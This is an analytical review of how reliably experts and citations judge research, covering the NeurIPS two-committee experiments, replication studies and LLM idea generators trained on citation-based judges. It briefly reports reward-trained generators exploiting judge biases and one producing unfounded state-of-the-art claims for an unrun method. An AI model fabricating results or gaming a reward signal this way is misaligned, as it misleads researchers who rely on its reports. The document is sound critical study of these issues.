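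Allen, Jones and colleagues (2009) avoided that problem in *Looking for Landmarks* by keeping the scores private. They worked for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research. Pairs of reviewers graded 716 papers from "for the record" to "landmark" within about six months of publication. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.13 between the paired reviewers.

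The researchers then dropped 29 papers whose two reviewers differed by more than one grade. For the remaining 687, the combined grades correlated at 0.45 with citations three years later. They also correlated at 0.445 with F1000Prime scores, which suggests that two separate groups of experts saw some of the same qualities. But only 48 of the papers were on F1000Prime, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. F1000Prime's experts had recommended three of the six papers that the Wellcome reviewers called landmarks.

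### Journal prestige and noisy citations

The Wellcome reviewers' grades correlated even more strongly with the journal's impact factor, at 0.625. The reviewers could see where each paper had appeared. They may have given higher grades to papers in famous journals, or famous journals may publish better papers.

In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) tried to separate these explanations using the Wellcome grades and 5,811 papers from F1000Prime. Among F1000Prime papers with similar citation counts (90 to 110), experts were about ten times as likely to call a paper "exceptional" when it came from a journal with an impact factor above 20 as when it came from one below 10. When they adjusted for impact factor, the correlation between two Wellcome reviewers' grades fell from 0.36 to 0.15.

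Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki conclude that the journal's name biases experts. This is plausible, but the comparison assumes that papers with equal citations are equally good. If citations are a noisy measure of quality, papers in famous journals could still be better on average than equally cited papers elsewhere, and some of the difference in scores would be deserved.

By the researchers' own estimate, citations are very noisy. They treat a reviewer's score as the paper's merit plus an independent error. The correlation between two reviewers is then

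r = V_merit / (V_merit + V_error)

where V stands for variance. For the Wellcome reviewers, r was 0.36, so merit accounted for 36% of the variation in one reviewer's scores. The same approach works for citations. If c is the share of their variation that reflects merit, the correlation between one reviewer's score and citations should be √(0.36 × c). The observed correlation was 0.38, which gives c = 0.40. By this calculation, about six years of citations are roughly as good a guide to a paper's merit as one expert who reads it.

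The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a famous journal brings a paper both higher grades and more citations, the formula counts the journal's influence as merit. Removing everything associated with the impact factor lowers both shares to about 15%, though the figure for citations is very uncertain. The true shares probably lie between the original and adjusted estimates. This matters when training a model on citation counts, because luck largely averages out over many papers but an advantage from journal prestige does not.

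Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki suggest that the impact factor may be the least bad measure available, since several people usually help decide what a journal publishes. But they estimate that even the average judgement of three reviewers would reflect error more than merit.

### Two committees for the same paper

The NeurIPS experiments tested group decisions directly. NeurIPS is a leading conference on machine learning, and researchers compete to present papers there. In 2014, its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report what happened to the 166 papers that completed the process:

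| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 74% of papers, most of which both rejected. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kappa is 0.33, higher than for pairs of F1000Prime experts but still low for decisions that affect careers.

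Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). With leniency removed, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

They note that this matches the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, if individual reviewers have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three should have a reliability of 0.75. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers. If discussion brought their scores closer together, some of the apparent agreement about quality would have existed only within that committee.

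The conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Once again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

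The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and the researchers counted these as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. But many of the disputed papers were borderline, and if a borderline paper counts as consistent with either decision, disagreement falls to 16.0% of the full set. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the reviewers within each committee were unanimous.

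The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A conference that accepted fewer papers would therefore have made more arbitrary choices.

### Do the scores predict later influence?

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example by counting references. They add that some inconsistency may be useful when reviewers make mistakes, because it keeps one kind of paper from losing every time.

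Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of 414 papers accepted in 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation between a paper's average score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores had essentially no power to predict influence among accepted papers.

They also traced 680 rejected papers that had been published elsewhere, and among these, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, the accepted papers covered a narrower range of scores, which lowers a correlation even when reviewers judge good and poor papers equally well. Citations are noisy too, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the reviewers couldn't recognize good work.

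### Findings that fail to replicate

A more independent check is to repeat a study and see whether the result holds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones*, examined papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the social sciences. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. The gap remained after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the papers that failed acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is more interesting.

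The three projects covered fewer than 150 papers, so a few famous ones could have a large effect on the averages. A failed replication can also be a mistake, or reflect a difference between the two experiments.

Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) studied a much larger sample in *A Discipline-Wide Investigation of the Replicability of Psychology Papers over the Past Two Decades*. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each of 14,126 papers was to replicate, and found no relationship between these estimates and citations. Papers with more media attention had lower estimates. For any one paper, such an estimate is weaker evidence than repeating the experiment. But neither analysis found that more cited papers were more reliable, as they would be if citations were a good guide to whether a finding is true.

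## Research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

Experts' ratings of a research proposal can be tested by carrying out the proposal and having other experts score the result. Three researchers at Stanford University did this in two linked studies, using ideas from people and from a language model. The model's ideas scored higher as proposals, but no longer scored higher once people had carried them out.

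### Scoring the proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, to write one idea each. The ideas were all about prompting, which means changing a model's instructions to get better results. Writers chose from seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics, and Si, Yang and Hashimoto matched each human idea with a model's idea on the same topic.

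The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic (only about 200 of them distinct) and ranked the distinct ones. The researchers took 49 of its top-ranked ideas, and the first author picked a second set of 49 by hand from the same pool.

All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a single style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the model's ideas from people's were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the model's proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words compared with about 900 for the human ones, so some of the model's advantage may reflect the preference for longer text that raters show elsewhere.

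Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, scored the proposals without knowing their source. They wrote 298 reviews. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas | Model's ideas | Model's ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
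| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty held up whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea for the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

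### How far the reviewers agreed

Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and tested how often the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers at AI conferences, who see finished papers, agree more often by the same measure.

The published spreads of the overall scores tell a similar story. Within the three groups of ideas, single reviews had an average variance of 3.24. The ideas' mean scores, from about 2.3 reviews each, had a variance of 1.56. If V_idea is the variance that comes from differences the reviewers agree on and V_error is everything else, then

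V_idea + V_error = 3.24

V_idea + V_error/2.3 = 1.56

This gives V_idea = 0.27, so only about 17% of the variation in the ideas' mean scores reflects what the reviewers agreed on. The expected correlation between these scores and any later outcome is therefore at most √0.17, or 0.41. Averages over a group of ideas are much less noisy, which is why a difference in novelty could still be detectable.

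Overall scores also correlated only weakly with feasibility (0.10), but strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73).

### Carrying out the ideas

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited people to turn the proposals into experiments. Each participant chose some topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method.

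Forty-three people finished their projects. The 19 with human ideas spent an average of 113 hours, and the 24 with the model's ideas spent an average of 94. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or the model.

| Score | Human ideas, before and after | Change | Model's ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
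| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas went from leading on every measure to trailing on every measure. The new human lead is less certain than this drop. It is significant on every measure except novelty if each review is treated as independent, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. When the reviews of each idea are averaged, the lead is not significant on any measure. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

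### What the results revealed

Reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and some scored it on the assumption that it would. Once the method had been carried out, reviewers could see how it performed. One of the model's ideas, called Empathetic Cascading Networks, did little better than prompting a model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed weaknesses that had rarely come up in the proposal reviews, such as missing comparisons with other methods and heavy use of computing power.

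Reviewers liked some proposals partly for experiments that were too expensive to run. One AI-generated proposal included recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate outputs in several languages, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. In all, six AI-generated ideas and no human ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

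The fall in the novelty score is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. The later reviewers could count more recent papers as existing work, but that was also true for the human ideas, whose novelty score didn't fall. Perhaps the model's proposals described familiar methods in a way that made them sound new. The second group of reviewers also spent longer on each review (53 minutes rather than 32), which may have helped them notice this.

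### How strong the test is

The two studies test whether experts can predict the quality of research from a description. Scores given after the research was carried out are a better standard for checking those predictions than a second opinion on the same proposal, but they are still human judgments. The effectiveness score comes closest to an independent measure, because reviewers were asked whether the method had beaten established alternatives in the experiments.

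For individual ideas, scores before and after execution hardly correlated, with values from −0.32 to 0.21 depending on the score and the group. This is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because a study of this size could easily have missed even the strongest correlation the first scores allowed. Noise in those scores limits the correlation to about 0.41, and with 24 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero.

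The size of the fall is probably overstated as well. Among the ideas that people carried out, the model's had scored 1.17 points higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness. Across all the ideas in the first study, the lead was only 0.38 points, or 0.47 for the set picked by hand. Because the scores were so noisy, much of the extra lead was probably luck and would have disappeared if new reviewers had scored the same ideas, even without any experiments. Measured from the smaller lead, the model's ideas lost about 1.1 points relative to the human ones rather than 1.8, which is still enough to erase the lead.

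Only one person carried out each idea, so a poor result could mean a weak idea or weak work. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average, but 43 people are too few to balance the groups closely. The people given the model's ideas spent 19 fewer hours on them, but they had published more (a median of 11 papers, compared with 5) and said they knew the topic better. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their papers about equally faithful to the original ideas, so a large difference in the quality of the work seems unlikely.

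### Forecasts checked against benchmarks

Published experimental results can be used to judge research ideas without relying on reviewers' scores. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of methods, each pair compared within one paper on at least three benchmarks. The forecaster reads descriptions of both methods and predicts which one won on more benchmarks.

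Twenty-five experts made predictions on 45 pairs of research ideas, with five experts for each pair. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of consensus because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The experts did share a bias, as they often favored mathematically complex methods that performed worse.

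The experts spent only nine minutes on each prediction. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Picking the best expert on each topic gives an accuracy of 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only by looking at the correct answers.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, with help from a paper search, was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without that training, it did no better than guessing. The trained system was also right on 63.6% of comparisons among 35 of the ideas from the execution study, whose results nobody had published. So descriptions of ideas contain some information about what will work, and a model can learn to use it from results rather than people's ratings.

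### Newer models

Ratings of models' ideas have risen considerably since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared proposals from 14 models and several research agents in more than 6,000 blind votes. GPT-5.1 came first, 464 points ahead of GPT-4o, which implies it would win about 94% of their head-to-head comparisons.

One difference between the systems was the amount of detail. Low-ranked systems often wrote short, general overviews, while the leaders supplied equations, algorithms and experimental plans. Between systems of similar strength, the longer proposal won 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the criterion. Detail can improve an idea or just make it look finished. Chen and colleagues included no human ideas and carried out none of the proposals, so their votes can't be used to tell whether the added detail made the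 ideas better.

Rating ideas one or two at a time can also hide repetition, because a reviewer might reasonably like each proposal without noticing that the model keeps writing the same kind. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked them for ideas. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified the models' ideas and the human ideas in the papers. Only 12.1% of the human ideas were motivated by the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Letting a model reason at length before answering widened the gap. However, the human ideas had already passed peer review, and the comparison measures variety rather than quality.

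*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating the 2024 comparison. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers from 2026, and each proposal and paper received two reviews. The table gives the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the papers, the models on average and the best-rated model.

| Score | Papers | Six models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
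| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The models did worst on expected success, the quality that execution tests most directly. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which beat the papers on presentation, contribution and soundness, scored below them on expected success. This fits the earlier finding that models' ideas look better than they work, but the comparison favors the papers. Researchers had already carried out the work in the papers and chosen to release it, and abstracts usually report results, so reviewers had more reason to expect success. Reviewers also labeled 86% of the model proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so they could often tell which were which. Several of the models, such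 as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were also among their developers' smaller ones.

All three 2026 studies evaluated only proposals, so it is still unknown whether ratings of ideas from the newest models fall as much when people carry the ideas out.

### Training on ratings or on results

Developers can already train models on ratings of ideas. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral researchers rate 2,000 ideas each, then built a reward model from each person's ratings and used it to train a small idea generator. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30, which could be due to chance. Nobody carried out the ideas, so even a clear preference wouldn't show that the generators had learned to propose better research.

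The alternative is to reward ideas for their results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that turns AI-generated ideas into code, runs the experiments and measures whether performance improves. On two problems in training language models, a search that built on the most successful ideas found within ten rounds methods that clearly beat standard ones. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of feedback worked less well. The model settled on safe, simple ideas, which raised the average result but not the best one.

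## A model trained on citation counts

Rewarding research ideas for their results works only where the experiments are quick and cheap, but citation counts already exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these counts to train two language models. A judge learned to predict which of two papers has more citations, and a generator learned to propose ideas that the judge preferred. Their method, which they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, works like RLHF, except that the labels come from citation counts instead of raters.

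### From citation counts to a judge

The papers came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers from up to the end of 2024, with their titles, abstracts, dates and citation counts. Because older papers and busier fields collect more citations, they matched papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair only if the gap in citations was large enough:

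c_high − c_low ≥ 8 and (c_high − c_low) / c_high ≥ 0.3

A pair of papers with 20 and 12 citations meets both conditions, but a pair with 100 and 80 doesn't, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. These rules produced 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them from physics.

To train the judge, the researchers gave a language model the two titles, abstracts and dates and asked it to reason about them, then name the paper with more citations. The model made eight attempts at each pair, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

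advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind the right answers. The model learns nothing from a pair that it gets right every time or wrong every time.

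The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers from outside the training data. The two papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count, so the test pairs were more clear-cut than many of the training pairs. The largest Qwen3 judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training.

A judge's answer counted as correct only if it picked the more cited paper in both presentation orders. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, and a model that always picks the first paper would never pass. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more consistent answers. In an earlier version of the paper, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 7.0% to 72.1%. Its starting score was far below 25%, which probably reflects unusable or inconsistent answers more than bad judgment about papers.

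### Later papers, other fields and matched authors

A language model might recognize a famous paper instead of judging it. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of its base model. It was right on 81.4% of the pairs, up from 69.6% before training. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when these papers were less than a year old, and early citations may depend heavily on a paper's visibility.

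The judge transferred less well to biology, which wasn't in its training data. On 160 pairs of biology papers, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs. The earlier version of the paper also reports on eight judges trained only on computer science, seven of which improved in every other field. The eighth, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, improved in physics, from 59.4% to 65.8%, but got worse in mathematics, from 70.5% to 63.9%. There were only about 120 mathematics pairs, so the fall could be due to chance.

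Two more test sets address simpler explanations. One has 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and share a subfield and publication quarter, so the fame of the professor or their university can't decide which paper is more cited. The other has 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, with similarity measured by comparing numerical representations of their titles and abstracts.

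A model with a perfect score on these sets could still be influenced by other sources of popularity. The same professor can write one paper on a fashionable method and another on an unfashionable one. Two papers on the same topic can differ in how broadly they state their claims, and a broad claim may attract citations whether or not the work supports it.

### Merit, popularity or what the two share

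The judge also did well on two measures it wasn't trained to predict. It picked the paper with better reviews in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the paper with the higher Altmetric attention score in 86.3% of pairs. Tong and colleagues conclude that it learned community preferences beyond citations.

The choice of pairs makes both figures look more impressive than they are. For the ICLR test, the researchers first removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenths of each year's papers by average rating. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so the judge mostly had to tell papers that reviewers strongly favored from papers they clearly wanted to reject.

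A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how much this matters. Suppose that the judge's choices come from a hidden score that has a correlation of 0.44 with the reviewers' ratings, and that both follow a bell curve. On pairs that set the top tenth against the bottom tenth, the judge would be right about 88% of the time. On random pairs, it would be right only

1/2 + arcsin(0.44)/π = 64.5%

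of the time. Much of the agreement also came before any training on citations. In the earlier version of the paper, the untrained model scored 76.8% on the ICLR test and the trained judge 87.7%.

The attention scores in each Altmetric pair differed by at least 96 points and by at least half the higher score. The papers came from the pool for the main citation test, where each paper had a partner with far more or far fewer citations. Judging from how the researchers built the pairs, the widely discussed papers are probably often the highly cited ones too. If so, a judge that predicted only citations would do well on attention. Accuracy on pairs where the more discussed paper has fewer citations would be more informative.

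The ICLR result is some evidence that the judge learned more than popularity, because reviewers score a paper before most of its citations arrive. But reviewers may like fashionable topics and polished abstracts as much as later readers do. Most likely, the judge learned what merit and popularity have in common, plus some of what affects only citations. These tests can't measure the proportions.

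Separating merit from popularity would take pairs in which the two conflict. One source is replication research, where the papers that failed to replicate had more citations, so a judge of popularity would tend to choose them. There are few such papers, but benchmark results are more plentiful. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, each labeled by which idea performed better. Wen and colleagues built their forecasting test from similar pairs. Someone could run the citation judge on the pairs where the losing idea came from the more cited paper. If it still usually picked the winner, it would have learned something about merit that citations don't explain, although benchmarks measure only one kind of merit.

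Papers on which reviewers and citations disagree provide a weaker test. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reviews and then rewarded it for ratings that matched later citations. They tested it on 2,365 AI papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.612 across all the papers and at 0.776 on the 1,000 most cited, where the human reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.492.

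The model therefore did more than copy reviewers, but it was still judged against citations, which Rasool and colleagues call a "noisy attention proxy". The human correlation of 0.492 is also hard to reconcile with their other data. Reviewers' average rating was 5.32 for the most cited tenth of these papers and 5.06 for the least cited, a smaller difference than that correlation would normally produce.

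### Turning the judge into a reward

Whatever the judge learned, the generator learned to satisfy it. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. For each starting paper, it writes a group of G ideas, and a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate:

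r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses, and Σ adds up the results against all the other ideas. Suppose there are four ideas. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Training used groups of eight ideas, so there were 28 comparisons for each starting paper.

The rewards in a group always average one half, so eight bad ideas receive the same total reward as eight good ones. Training only moves the generator towards whatever the judge rates higher within each group. A slight bias in the judge can become a strong one in the generator, as can happen with flattery.

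### What the 81.5% win rate measures

Tong and colleagues used 200 starting papers to compare the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. A panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) preferred the trained generator's ideas 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas.

Each model on the panel had to pick the idea with the "higher citation count", assuming both appeared at the same time. The judge that supplied the reward had received the same instructions. The win rate therefore shows only that training on one model's citation predictions produced ideas that other models also predicted would be cited more.

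Much of the improvement didn't depend on citation data. When the researchers used an untrained model as the judge, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of the time. Learning from citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points for starting papers from later in the year.

The trained generator was also roughly level with much larger models. It won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. These three models were also the judges on the panel, which would have put the trained generator at a disadvantage if models rate their own writing higher.

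Tong and colleagues defend the panel by reporting that it picked the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But published abstracts describe finished work, and their writers were not trained to score well with a language model. The panel's accuracy could be much lower on text from a generator that has learned what such models rate highly.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt language models' ratings of ideas. A model that could search papers from before June 2023 generated 100 ideas, and Jiang then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored highly if it resembled a paper that was widely cited or had appeared at a leading conference. These scores correlated negatively with a second model's ratings of the ideas' novelty (−0.29) and expected impact (−0.22). Vague, ambitious ideas tended to get high ratings from the second model but match none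 of the later papers.

That judge was a single mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, and Jiang concedes that his method penalizes original ideas nobody has pursued yet. Newer judges agree better with people. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts. But experts' scores for AI-generated ideas fell sharply once people carried the ideas out, so a judge that matches experts on proposals could make the same mistakes.

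Tong and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation by language models may not reflect an idea's real potential, and they suggest carrying out some of the ideas. They also note that some important papers gather citations slowly, the subfields used for matching are coarse, and the judge reads only titles and abstracts. Taste includes other skills that they didn't train, such as seeing whether an experiment is feasible.

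### The case for community judgment

Tong and colleagues argue that citations are a better guide to scientific taste than individual ratings. They cite Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. Rating research ideas by hand is also expensive, and a few raters can't represent a whole field.

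Counting citations from many researchers reduces random error but not shared bias. Researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so an early lead in citations can grow. Zhong and colleagues, who measured how well models anticipate a field's next papers, say that matching a community's choices isn't the same as having scientific merit. A proposal that matches none of those papers may be a good direction that the community missed.

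A single community standard also hides differences in taste between researchers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals. Some had opposite preferences on the same pair, for example when one proposal was more novel and the other more widely applicable. Fan and colleagues start from a model of the community's preferences and adjust it to each researcher using 15 comparisons. That seems a better use of community data than treating it as the final answer, at least for a tool that helps someone choose their next project.

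### Citations per year for a given goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that the papers in Tong and colleagues' pairs have different goals, so a judge can rely on the popularity of a topic or the phrasing of the results. Kale and colleagues used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the rates into five bands, the lowest being about 0.3 citations a year or less and the highest 40 or more.

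The reward model chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one band 90.6% of the time.

This only partly answers their own objection. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data don't systematically compare different ideas for the same goal. The bands also adjust for a paper's age but not its subfield, which Tong and colleagues matched. The model could therefore predict a high band from a goal in a crowded area, without using the idea. This is an inference from the design. Testing the reward model with the ideas removed would show how much of its accuracy comes from the goal.

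Kale and colleagues then trained a generator with this reward. Three OpenAI models compared its ideas with the original papers' ideas and judged 51.66% of them impactful by majority vote, up from 30.66% before training. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the same ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. All three models ranked the trained generator above the untrained one, so the improvement is more informative than the percentages.

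One of the generator's ideas was a method for detecting faked faces. Its description included a claim of state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks with far fewer labeled examples, although nobody had run the method. The researchers had tried to keep results out of the training data, but a generator rewarded for resembling highly cited work can evidently still learn to generate such claims.

### Learning from journal acceptance

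Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on where papers were published. They argue that citations take years to arrive and depend on prestige and personal networks, whereas acceptance records the decision of editors and reviewers. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight fields into four tiers. The models read a short pitch containing a paper's question and theory, but not its methods, results, authors or journal, and predicted the journal's tier.

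The table sets the three approaches side by side. The accuracies aren't comparable across rows because the tasks differ.

| Study | Training signal | Task | Accuracy after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citation counts | Choose one of two papers | 82.7% | 69.7%, same model before training |
| Kale and colleagues | Citations per year | Choose one of five bands | 48.0% | 27.7%, GPT-5 |
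| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier | Choose one of four tiers | 55.0% (public administration) to 85.5% (psychology) | 34.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average |

In management research, Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The most accurate trained model was right on 59.2% of 120 pitches. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie, and 11 leading language models averaged 31.1%.

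The experts were at a disadvantage. The model had learned from 4,479 pitches labeled with the correct tier, while the experts had to judge without the methods and results that a reviewer would normally see. The experts agreed with each other much more on the order of the pitches (an alpha of 0.31) than on the exact tiers (a kappa of 0.05). They seem to have had a rough shared sense of which pitches were better, but disagreed about where to draw the lines between tiers.

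The same was true of the language models. When choosing the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after. Much of the large lead in the four-tier test may therefore come from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie.

Journal tiers aren't fully independent of citations either. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked the experts' tiers against citation metrics and published journal rankings. A model could also learn which topics each journal favors. The researchers argue that untrained models would then have done better than chance, but this doesn't follow, because an untrained model hasn't been trained on which topics go with which tier. When they cut the pitches down to short statements, one small model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though GPT-4.1's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

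Gong and colleagues describe journal tiers as a proxy for a field's judgment, not a measure of merit, and warn that models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They propose using the models to sort submissions, leaving the uncertain ones to human reviewers. If journals did this, the models' choices would enter the publication record, and later models would learn from them.
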